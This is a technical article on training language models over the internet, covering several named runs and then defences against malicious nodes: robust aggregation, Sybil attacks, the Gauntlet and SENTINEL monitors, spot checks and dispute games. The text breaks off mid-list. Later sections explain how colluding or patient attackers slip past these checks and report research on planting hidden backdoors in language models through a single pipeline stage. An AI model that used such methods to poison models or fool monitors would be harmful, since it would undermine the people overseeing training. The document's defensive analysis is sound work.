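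The plan was to train the model on 20 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25% because each question has four possible answers. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, it scored 63.7%. INTELLECT-1, a model a quarter of its size trained on slightly less text, scored 70.3%.

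It is unclear what, if anything, went wrong. The checkpoint came from an unfinished run, and Nous deliberately chose broad training data over texts that raise benchmark scores. DeMo's compression may also have hurt the model, since DeMo did worse than SparseLoCo in the earlier experiments. Consilience shows that a 40-billion-weight model can be kept in training over the internet, but there is little evidence so far that the resulting model is good.

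Nous Research started with approved participants and called practical verification "still an open problem". Its nodes can't verify each other's work by checking that results match bit for bit, because honest machines get slightly different numbers and hold slightly different copies of the model.

### Covenant-72B: an open run with 20 places

A round of Covenant-72B, the open run that paid its participants, went as follows:

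1. Each node took 30 local steps within a fixed window of 20 minutes.
2. It compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded the result to its own online storage at the company Cloudflare.
3. A validator scored the submissions, using a system called Gauntlet, and selected up to 20.
4. Every node downloaded the selected updates and applied their average to its copy of the model.

Nodes sent everything through storage, so they never had to connect to one another directly, and a slow upload did not hold up a ring of nodes. This also made the network dependent on one company's servers.

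Lidin's team designed the rewards to attract slightly more nodes than there were places, so that a spare could take over when one left. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. The validator excluded the others because there was no room, or because their work looked poor or copied. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. The true number may be higher because the team counted blockchain identities, which can change owners.

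Low turnout disrupted the learning rate schedule. The team had planned for the rate to fall gradually, but with fewer nodes than expected the model needed more steps to get through its text, so they held the rate flat for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. A single company can usually fix this schedule in advance because it knows how many chips it will have.

Synchronising Covenant-72B took an average of 70 seconds, which gives a utilisation of 94.5%. Lidin and colleagues compare this with 82% for INTELLECT-1. The gain is impressive because Covenant-72B is seven times larger and synchronised after 30 steps instead of 100. Most of the gain comes from compression, which made a node's whole update about a fifth of the size of INTELLECT-1's.

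But 94.5% is the share of time not spent communicating, and it doesn't measure how fully the chips were used during the 20 minutes. A node that finished its 30 steps early would have had to wait for the window to close. Each node processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. By the six-operations rule, that is about 540 trillion operations per second for each of its eight chips, or roughly a quarter of a B200's rated speed at 16-bit precision. The older INTELLECT-1 made better use of its hardware on this measure, since its global runs reached 36% of the H100's rated speed even after subtracting the time spent communicating.

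### The bandwidth figures do not add up

Lidin and colleagues say that the 70-second figure is based on speeds of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Those speeds are too low to finish in 70 seconds. Even after 146-fold compression, one update for the model's 72.7 billion weights is about 15.9 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take 145 seconds, twice the reported total. Downloading the updates of 19 other nodes would take another 10 minutes. Utilisation would then be about 62%.

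The speeds are most likely in megabytes per second, not megabits, which would make them eight times faster. The upload would then take 18 seconds, and the downloads would take 76 seconds with all 20 places filled, or 63 with the average number of contributors. The total is still a little over 70 seconds, but close enough for a rough average.

The same paper gives a second example, in which a model with 8 billion weights trained across 15 nodes needed 12 seconds of communication at the same speeds. If that run used the same compression, the transfers would take about 65 seconds at speeds in megabits per second, or 8 seconds in megabytes per second. The reported time is closer to the latter, which again suggests that the speeds are in megabytes per second.

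The choice of unit greatly affects who can take part. If the figures are in megabytes, a participant needs a connection of about 4 gigabits per second for downloads and 0.9 for uploads. A commercial data centre can easily provide that, but few homes have it.

### How good is the model?

Lidin's team tested Covenant-72B against K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, both of similar size and trained in ordinary clusters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no worked examples in the prompt. INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report partly because that report used five examples.

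| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience (unfinished) | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |

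Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two centrally trained models, though it was trained on little more than half as much text as Llama 2. This result is the best evidence so far that an open network can train a useful model.

The comparison is weaker evidence that decentralised training does not reduce quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the three models learned from different data with different recipes. Covenant's lead on MMLU also depends on the last 1.3% of its training, when the team switched to higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Just before that, its score was 62.5, below the other two models. To isolate the effect of the network, somebody would have to train the same model on the same text in a single cluster, which would be expensive.

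The chat version solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chat version, but it followed precise instructions much better, scoring 64.7% against 45.5%. The team did this final tuning separately, outside the open network, so the scores reflect that tuning as well as the decentralised run.

### Home computers

Pluralis's run is the main test of ordinary home hardware. Its 303 participants supplied more than 1,700 consumer GPUs over three weeks, many on connections slower than 100 megabits per second.

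The 1,700 GPUs did only a small amount of training. Their total of 1.6 × 10²¹ operations over three weeks averages about 900 trillion per second. Snewin gives the speed of an RTX 3090 gaming card as about 36 trillion operations per second, so 25 such cards running at full speed throughout could have done the same work, as could two or three H100s at the pace of INTELLECT-1. The GPUs were not all online together, and those that were online lost much of their time to slow links and failed exchanges. Contributions were also very uneven. Only 78 participants performed more than 10¹⁸ operations each, which takes an RTX 3090 less than eight hours at full speed.

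Newer home-computer projects have not added much evidence so far. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a model card from 2026, describes a starting model that volunteers are supposed to train together. The published model has random weights and can't produce coherent text. Its size is unclear because the listed configuration implies 658 million weights, while the description and file sizes fit 502 million.

### Why reinforcement learning suits loose networks

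In pre-training, all nodes must regularly agree on a new set of weights. Much of reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after pre-training, needs no such agreement. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Any number of machines can write answers without communicating with one another.

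Prime Intellect used this division of labour for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that anyone could join to generate answers, while a trusted cluster did all the training. Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800.

In each cycle, the workers produced 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming problems. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The trainer compared each score with the average for its problem. If 4 of the 16 answers were right, the average was 0.25, so before any rescaling the right answers were 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The update then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. When all 16 answers were right, or all were wrong, there was nothing to learn from the comparison, so the system discarded them and requested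 more.

This arrangement avoids several problems of pre-training. A slow worker just delivers fewer answers, and if a worker drops out, the network loses only that worker's unsent answers. Workers also need much less memory than trainers, because they store no gradients or optimiser averages. They upload only text and a few scores, and the text would total about half a gigabyte for the whole network even if all 4,096 answers reached the maximum length of 32,000 tokens.

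Most of the traffic went to the workers, which had to download 62 gigabytes of new weights after every update. Relay servers delivered the weights in an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 megabits per second. Meanwhile, workers carried on with weights that were two steps old. In an earlier test by Jaghouar and colleagues on a model with 1.5 billion weights, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm.

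Old weights do less damage here than in ordinary data parallelism, where they make the gradient out of date. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is correct whichever weights produced it, and the trainer calculates the gradient from its current weights. But the weights can't be too old, because a much older model makes different mistakes from the one being trained.

In the main run, enough checked answers to fill a batch had arrived 29 minutes after each broadcast, and training on a batch took 21 minutes. The team reports that overlapping the stages kept the training chips almost constantly busy. But a worker on an 80-megabit line would need 1 hour and 43 minutes for each download and would always be about four or five steps behind, which is at or beyond the longest delay tested.

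In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so the open network did roughly four-fifths of the work. Harder problems could raise that share, since the model would need more attempts for each useful success. Training, the remaining fifth, still needs a cluster. Prime Intellect also ran the validators, the relay servers and the program that assigned tasks, so strangers could take part but could not directly change the model's weights.

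The system assigned problems by a formula based on each worker's address, so that dishonest workers couldn't pick the easy ones. It also checked a sample of answers with TOPLOC, a method for detecting whether a worker had used the right model. A worker caught cheating lost its place and part of its stake.

The improvement in the model was small. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which its developers had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

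| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the goals. INTELLECT-2 was a success as a test of the network, but a different starting model would have given a better idea of how much training on such a network can improve a model.

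Prime Intellect does not seem to have continued in this direction. According to Epoch AI, it trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. In October 2026, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) presented the company's coding agent and the hosted computing environments and models it runs on. The company may still return to open networks, but its recent work does not suggest that it found them the best way to train a stronger model.

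### From tens of servers to thousands of strangers

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that 10 to 20 powerful servers scattered over the internet can pre-train a model with tens of billions of weights and spend most of each round computing. Adding more nodes to the same design would be difficult because each Covenant-72B node downloads every selected update. With 1,000 contributors, each node would download about 2 terabytes per round, which would take over an hour even at 500 megabytes per second, compared with 20 minutes of computing. INTELLECT-2 used hundreds of nodes, but only for work that they could do separately.

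Covenant-72B's weights alone take up 145 gigabytes, six times the memory of an RTX 3090 graphics card, so home computers would have to split each copy of the model into a pipeline, with each computer running some of the layers. Nobody has shown that this works at anything like Covenant-72B's scale.

The runs also provide little evidence of how well these networks resist determined attackers. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only approved participants, and Pluralis mainly checked that workers were running the right software. Covenant-72B's participants included strangers with a financial reason to cheat, and its validator rejected some of their work. But good benchmark scores can't show that the validator caught every harmful contribution, because an attacker might want the model to misbehave only on a few chosen inputs. Researchers have to stage attacks themselves to find out how much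 harm a hostile node can do without being caught.

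## What theory and attack tests show about incorrect submissions

How easily a network can spot an incorrect submission depends largely on what caused it.

| Cause | What the node sends | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware | Real work with some wrong numbers | Very large values, though some errors look normal |
| Stale work | A real update calculated from old weights | A poor fit with the current model |
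| Copied work | Another node's update | It suits the other node's text better than its own |
| Skipped work | Zeros or plausible-looking numbers | It does not improve the model |
| Sabotage | Whatever does the most harm unnoticed | Possibly nothing |

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a case in which a participant with no bad intent changes the training recipe to earn more and makes the result worse.

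A participant who skips work to make money will stop once cheating costs more than it earns, so rewards and penalties can deter this kind of cheating. They may not deter a saboteur, who may be willing to lose money and may do honest work for weeks to gain the network's trust.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose four honest nodes compute gradients of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4 for the same weight. Their average is 1.0. If a fifth node sends −9, the average becomes −1, and the weight moves in the wrong direction. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in general that a single Byzantine node that knows the other submissions can set the average to any value. Counting some nodes' submissions more than others, in fixed proportions, does not prevent this.

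A network could instead use the submission with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one Byzantine node but not two working together. Suppose two of them join the four honest nodes, and one sends −100 while the other sends −19.2. The average of all six numbers is then −19.2. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the numbers, so the rule picks the second attacker's submission.

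### Rules that limit the damage

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a result that a few extreme values cannot move far. With the five numbers from the first example (0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −9), the main rules work like this:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each weight, the rule sorts the nodes' values and takes the middle one, here 0.9. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses this rule and a close relative, the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. That gives 0.87.
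- **Krum.** Suppose at most f of the n nodes are bad. Krum gives each submission a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the submission with the lowest score. With one bad node among five, only the two nearest neighbours count. The score is 0.05 for 0.9, 0.10 for 1.0 and about 192 for −9, so Krum picks 0.9. Because it ignores distant submissions, an attacker gains nothing by sending an extreme value to help an accomplice. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a network needs at least seven nodes to withstand two bad ones.
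- **Centred clipping.** The rule starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far any submission can lie from it. With a guess of 0.9 and a limit of 0.5, the −9 counts as 0.4, and the average of the five is 0.88.

All these rules assume that fewer than half of the nodes are bad. If ten nodes send values near 1 and ten send values near −1, there is no way to tell from the values which ten are honest.

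The guarantees weaken well before that point. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's error as the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest submissions. It shows that no rule can guarantee an error below f/(n − 2f) when f of n nodes are bad. With 20 nodes, this minimum is 0.125 for two bad nodes, 0.5 for five and 4.5 for nine. The paper also gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum is a popular version of Krum that averages several of the lowest-scoring submissions, whereas Krum uses only one. With five bad nodes out of 20, MultiKrum's worst-case error is at least four times the theoretical minimum.

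Attackers can also stay within the normal spread of honest values and push slightly in the same direction every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a rule that looks only at the current round cannot fully correct for this, however long training lasts. The paper proposes that each node send a running average of its gradients. With 90% of the weight on past gradients, random noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size, while a constant push keeps its full strength and so stands out more.

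*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) tested clipping combined with random checks, in which some nodes recomputed others' gradients. Seven of the 16 nodes training an image classifier were malicious, and the network usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With two checkers per step, which took an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered from every type of attack tested. The medians, and clipping without the checks, failed against most of them. Robust rules therefore seem more useful for limiting damage until a network finds the attacker than as a complete defence.

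### When honest nodes look like outliers

Robust rules favour gradients that agree with each other, so they can treat an honest node with unusual data as a bad one. Suppose 11 nodes hold data that gives a gradient of +1 and 10 hold data that gives −1. The average is about 0.05, but the median is +1, the same as if the other ten nodes had been left out.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this effect on models that recognise handwritten digits. In the first test, all 20 nodes were honest, but they held different data and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, 5 of 25 nodes copied an honest node. The table shows the models' accuracy.

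| Rule | All nodes honest | Five nodes copy another |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

In the first test, models trained with Krum and the median learned the common digits but not the rare ones. In the second, all five copies were of the same honest node's work, which made that node's data look typical. Participants who copy work only to get paid could therefore do as much harm as deliberate attackers.

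The proposed solution, bucketing, randomly sorts the nodes into small groups and averages each group before applying the robust rule. The group averages resemble one another more than the individual submissions do. But *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that one bad node corrupts its whole group's average. With 4 bad nodes out of 20 and groups of two, up to 4 of the 10 groups may be bad. With groups of three, up to 4 of the 7 may be bad, which would leave the honest groups in the minority. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still lists extra computation and a lower tolerance for bad nodes as drawbacks of such methods.

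Language-model training avoids part of this problem because organisers can draw every node's text at random from the same public collection. If the data are skewed, however, the median can still differ from the average. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which the average is 1.5 but the median stays near 1.26 however many honest nodes take part.

Local steps and compression make it even harder to use aggregation rules that guard against incorrect submissions. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tests, even honest learners' changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, which leaves little agreement for a rule such as Krum to detect. In Covenant-72B, each node sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries. Taking the median of the submissions for each weight would give zero unless about half the nodes had sent that entry, so the model would hardly learn.

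### One person posing as many nodes

Relying on an honest majority of nodes offers little protection against a Sybil attack, in which one person registers many nodes under false identities. If a network has 20 honest nodes, an attacker who adds 21 false ones controls the majority, and may run them all on one computer.

Sometimes far fewer false nodes are enough. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier on ten honest nodes, each holding examples of a different digit. They added nodes that labelled every 1 as a 7. One false node cut the accuracy on 1s from 96.5% to 60.7%, and two cut it to zero. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, so an overall score would have largely hidden the damage. The two false nodes made up only a sixth of the network, but they outnumbered the one honest node that held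 any 1s.

Their defence, FoolsGold, gives less influence to nodes whose updates look too similar over time. It assumes that honest nodes' updates differ, whereas Krum works best when they are alike. Giving every node similar text therefore suits Krum, but could cause FoolsGold to reduce the influence of honest nodes. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found that in networks without a central server, FoolsGold's performance depends heavily on which nodes are connected.

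Most other defences make identities harder to obtain:

- **Checking identities.** *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) admits only participants with a verified identity. This may suit hospitals, but it ends permissionless entry and relies on an honest issuer.
- **Requiring work first.** Gorbunov and colleagues propose that a newcomer compute correct gradients for many steps before any of them count. An attacker's influence then depends on computing power instead of the number of identities.
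- **Building a reputation.** *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) weights votes by past behaviour and restricts newcomers' influence for a while. A patient attacker could still earn a good reputation before doing any harm.

Requiring a stake raises the price in money instead. None of these measures stops someone with enough hardware or money from gaining a majority.

### How Gauntlet scores submissions

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, measures whether each submission improves the model. It therefore doesn't need most submissions to be honest, though it does need enough good ones to fill the places. Lidin's team first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights on an open network. A round works as follows:

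1. Each node receives its own portion of the training text and uploads a pseudo-gradient within a short window at the end of the round.
2. The validator picks a few nodes at random, five per round in the first run. For each one, it measures the model's loss on a small batch of random text, applies the node's pseudo-gradient at reduced strength and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the node scores 0.004.
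3. The validator repeats this test on the text it assigned to the node. Real training on that text should reduce the loss more there than on random text. The outcome, +1 or −1, feeds into a running reliability mark. If node B copies node A's work, the update helps most with A's text, so B's mark stays near zero.
4. The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of nodes. A node fails if its upload is late, has the wrong format or comes from a model more than about three updates out of step. Each failure cuts its reliability mark by a quarter.
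5. Raw scores vary greatly from round to round, so the validator ranks the nodes it has tested and updates a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.
6. It multiplies the rating by the reliability mark. The best nodes, 15 in the first run and up to 20 in Covenant-72B, contribute to the model with equal weight.

Lidin and colleagues made the copying test stricter for Covenant-72B by giving a negative score to a node whose work improves the model more on random text than on its assigned text. They also scaled pseudo-gradients relative to the median size. If 19 pseudo-gradients have a size of 1 and a twentieth has a size of 100, scaling stops the large one from dominating the average.

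Each node's payment depends on the square of its score above the lowest score in the network. This encourages people to pool their hardware in one strong node. If pooling ten GPUs earns four times the score of a single-GPU node, the pooled node's share is proportional to 16, compared with a total of 10 for ten separate nodes. The rule makes false identities less profitable, but that may not deter someone whose aim is sabotage rather than profit.

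Gauntlet rewards nodes for useful results and does not require them to follow the exact training procedure. In a simulation, a node that processed 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly better rating than one that processed 400,000, while the rating of a node three steps behind soon fell. The 1.2-billion-weight model trained in the live run scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a text-continuation test, the same as a conventionally trained comparison model. Efficiency is hard to judge from this result because participants could choose how much text to process. Lidin and colleagues estimate that participants processed 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, against 120 billion for the comparison model.

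The 2025 paper acknowledges that its scoring may miss malicious behaviour and that a node with a good record can send one harmful update before its score falls. If the validator tests 5 of 25 nodes at random each round, each submission has an 80% chance of avoiding the loss test. Scaling limits the harm from a single update, but several attackers among the selected nodes could still shift the average by acting together. A small batch of random text also cannot reveal a change that affects only rare inputs.

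Gauntlet also relies on its validators being trustworthy, and they must put up a stake. In the 2025 version, anyone could join the network, but the validator with the largest stake chose which nodes' work counted and supplied the saved copies of the model. Other nodes had to follow its choices to keep their models synchronised.

### Why pipelines need a different defence

None of the aggregation rules protects the messages that pass along a pipeline. In data parallelism, several nodes estimate the same gradient, so a network can compare their estimates. In a pipeline, a worker sends activations for its own batch of text, and no other worker calculates the same numbers. The next stage uses them directly, so an error spreads through every later layer and distorts the loss and the gradients sent back to all the stages. Honest workers in later stages may look faulty because they received bad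 input.

Corrupted gradients passed between stages affect only the earlier stages. In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, replacing some workers' activations with zeros raised the loss from 3.82 to 11.76, while doing the same to gradients raised it only to 3.94. A pipeline still averages weight gradients within each stage, so it needs a robust averaging rule there as well.

### How SENTINEL watches a pipeline

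SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi's team at Pluralis published in March 2026, places trusted verifier nodes between the stages. They do not repeat the workers' calculations. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest average across workers

A similar average tracks the gradients. The verifier compares each worker's message with the running average on four measures: the average difference between the numbers, the distance after adjusting for scale, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and the difference in how the values are spread.

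The limits adjust to recent deviations. Suppose the middle half of these lies between 0.18 and 0.23, with a median of 0.20. That range is 0.05 wide, and by default the verifier allows 1.5 times this width on either side of the median, so it would flag anything outside 0.125 to 0.275. The software widens or narrows this band to keep the false alarm rate below a target, such as 1%.

A worker loses its place after five violations, or immediately if it exceeds a limit by a factor of 100. A hundred consecutive clean steps cancel one violation. When a verifier flags a worker, it notifies later verifiers so that they don't flag other workers for the same error. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the stored average gradient in place of the real one so that training can continue.

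The main tests used a model with 600 million weights on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. F1 combines the share of flagged workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that the system caught, and it is high only when both shares are high.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations set to zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
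| Activations 100 steps old | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Gradients 100 steps old | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradient noise within the normal range | 4.18 | 3.94 | 88% |
| Some gradient signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

Across more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL caught the most destructive attacks more reliably than the weak ones. Dolatabadi's team reports F1 scores above 90% in the paper's introduction and above 85% in its conclusion, but F1 was between 87% and 90% when attackers mixed methods. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, it was 79.6% because SENTINEL missed almost a third of the malicious workers. That model's loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack.

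For a long and expensive run, the last row of the table casts doubt on the team's argument that attacks too weak to detect do little harm. Loss rises from 3.82 to 3.99, or 4.5%, which is equivalent to cutting the training computation by a factor of about 2.5 if the relationship from Google's DiLoCo study applies. The exact factor is uncertain because the runs lasted only 5,000 steps, but a company would not regard losing that much computation as negligible.

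False alarms can also be a problem. In a test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, SENTINEL caught every worker that sent old activations, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest. In another test, it caught every attacker, even though they knew how it worked and tried to imitate its running averages. It still worked when up to 60% of the malicious workers acted together, but false alarms increased above that share.

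### What SENTINEL takes for granted

SENTINEL requires the verifiers and the workers that hold the first and last layers to be honest. In the tests, only honest workers also took part in the first 1,000 training steps, so that the verifiers could learn what normal messages look like. An organiser can meet these conditions by running those machines itself. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU. This is affordable, but the network then has a trusted operator.

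The method requires an honest majority of workers at every stage, which is stricter than requiring one overall. The main tests had exactly two malicious workers among the eight at each stage. If workers were instead placed at random, each with a 25% chance of being malicious, a stage of eight would have an 11% chance of having at least four malicious workers. Across 14 untrusted stages, the chance that at least one lacked an honest majority would be about 82%. With 100 workers per stage, that chance would be negligible. The method therefore suits a network with many spare workers better than one with barely enough to fill every stage.

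### Hidden harmful behaviour

Gauntlet and SENTINEL mainly protect a model's general performance, not its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that a participant who controls a single pipeline stage could plant hidden harmful behaviour that still worked in about 60% of cases after safety training. Dolatabadi's team lists such attacks among the threats SENTINEL does not cover.

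The best-tested defence so far protects a different kind of network, in which nodes fine-tune a finished language model and share adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which one of 16 nodes tried to make the others' models refuse requests that contained a secret word. Without a defence, the attacker's direct neighbours showed the hidden behaviour in 48% to 63% of trials on average. In one set-up, the behaviour hardly appeared for the first 12 rounds and then spread quickly, so a defence that starts only once the behaviour is visible may come too late.

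Their defence, CHORUS, has each node try out an adapter before merging it with its own. The nodes that received the same adapter run two tests of its behaviour and share their findings. In the main set-up, each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters, but the two together caught them all. CHORUS cut the hidden behaviour among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2% on average, and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. An older method rejected over a third of honest adapters and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

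These results cover only two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion, and one kind of hidden behaviour, unwanted refusals. CHORUS also needs an honest majority among every node's neighbours, so an attacker could defeat it by creating false identities.

The CHORUS approach is also hard to apply to a pipeline. A CHORUS node can query a complete model, but a pipeline worker holds only a few layers. Someone would have to assemble the whole model to test it, and would still need some idea of what behaviour to look for. Checking that a worker carried out its assigned calculation does not require that knowledge, because the correct result does not depend on the attacker's goal.

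## What tests show about recomputation, fingerprints and trusted hardware

The simplest way to check a calculation is to repeat it and compare the results, but repeating everything doubles the computation.

Moving the data needed to check a node's work can be as hard as repeating the computation. To rerun one node's 20-minute round of Covenant-72B, a checker would need eight comparable chips, the node's training text and the state of its optimiser. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, which come to about 580 gigabytes for this model at 32 bits each. Sending these averages would take almost an hour and a half at 110 megabytes per second, the upload speed that best fits the run's reported timings. A checker could avoid the transfer by duplicating all the node's work from the first round onwards instead of spot-checking individual rounds.

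### How many results to check

A network can save most of the cost by checking a random sample and punishing anyone it catches. Suppose it checks a share q of the results, and a cheat gains G whenever nobody looks. If a check always exposes cheating, and an exposed cheat gains nothing and pays a penalty P, then cheating earns on average

(1 − q) × G − q × P

This is negative only if the penalty P is more than (1 − q)/q times the gain G. The penalty must exceed 9 times the gain if the network checks 10% of results, and 99 times if it checks 1%. At 1%, a node that could save $100 by skipping a round would need to stake more than $9,900.

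False accusations raise the required penalty further. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TAO* that the penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. (They assume a cheat keeps the payment even when caught, which changes the factor slightly.) With a detection rate of 5%, the penalty must exceed 20 times the saving if the network never punishes an honest node, but 100 times if it punishes nodes for 4% of their honest results.

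Spot checks work better against habitual cheating than against rare sabotage. If 1% of results are checked, a node that submits 500 false results has less than a 1% chance of escaping every check, but a saboteur who needs only one harmful update has a 99% chance of escaping.

### Why checkers stop checking

These calculations assume that somebody does the checking. Suppose a check costs C, exposing a cheat earns the checker a reward R, and a false result that slips through costs the checker L. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) show in *opML* that checking pays only if the chance of cheating is above C/(R + L). If a check costs $1, the reward is $80 and the loss is $20, the threshold is 1%. This creates the verifier's dilemma, in which a good deterrent pushes cheating below that level, checkers who care only about money stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again.

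One remedy is to plant errors for checkers to find. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a network called TrueBit that orders nodes to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it. The jackpot has to cover all the checks that find nothing, so it must be at least a thousand times the cost of one check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the task to fund the checking. A training network would also have to keep the planted errors out of the model.

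Conway and colleagues prefer to test whether checkers are doing the work. Their method uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the data changes. The node that ran the computation first publishes only a hash of its result combined with its own address. Each checker is supposed to compute the result itself and hash it together with the checker's address. If this hash falls below a set threshold, which might happen for 0.1% of results, the checker must report it. A checker that skipped the work can't tell when to report, and loses a deposit if it misses a required report. If a check costs a tenth of a cent, a deposit of just over $1 is enough to make skipping unprofitable.

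Checkers could still get round this if one of them did the calculation and passed the result to the others. The scheme also works only if every honest machine gets exactly the same result, because a difference in the last digit produces an entirely different hash.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision, and they round after each operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has room for about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

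(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different models of GPU split them differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with just four products:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The right answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0.

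Each training step builds on the result of the last, so tiny differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU. They used the same data order, random seed and software, with the software's deterministic settings switched on, but the weights still diverged. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched, so those settings solve the problem only if every node uses the same type of GPU.

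A network that required exact matches would therefore flag honest nodes as cheating. If it allowed differences instead, it would have to ensure that dishonest nodes couldn't exploit them to get false results accepted.

### Finding the first wrong operation

Even when two results clearly differ, somebody has to decide which is right. A judge who could rerun the whole job wouldn't have needed to hire anyone. A dispute game lets a judge with very little computing power settle the matter. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built one for machine learning at the start-up Gensyn. Two trainers do the same job, and a referee compares their work:

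1. Each trainer saves the state of the model at intervals and sends the referee a hash of the final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each trainer sends the hashes of its saved states. Both trainers started from the same weights, so the referee can find the last saved state on which they agree and the first on which they don't.
3. The trainers rerun only the stretch between those two states, saving more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
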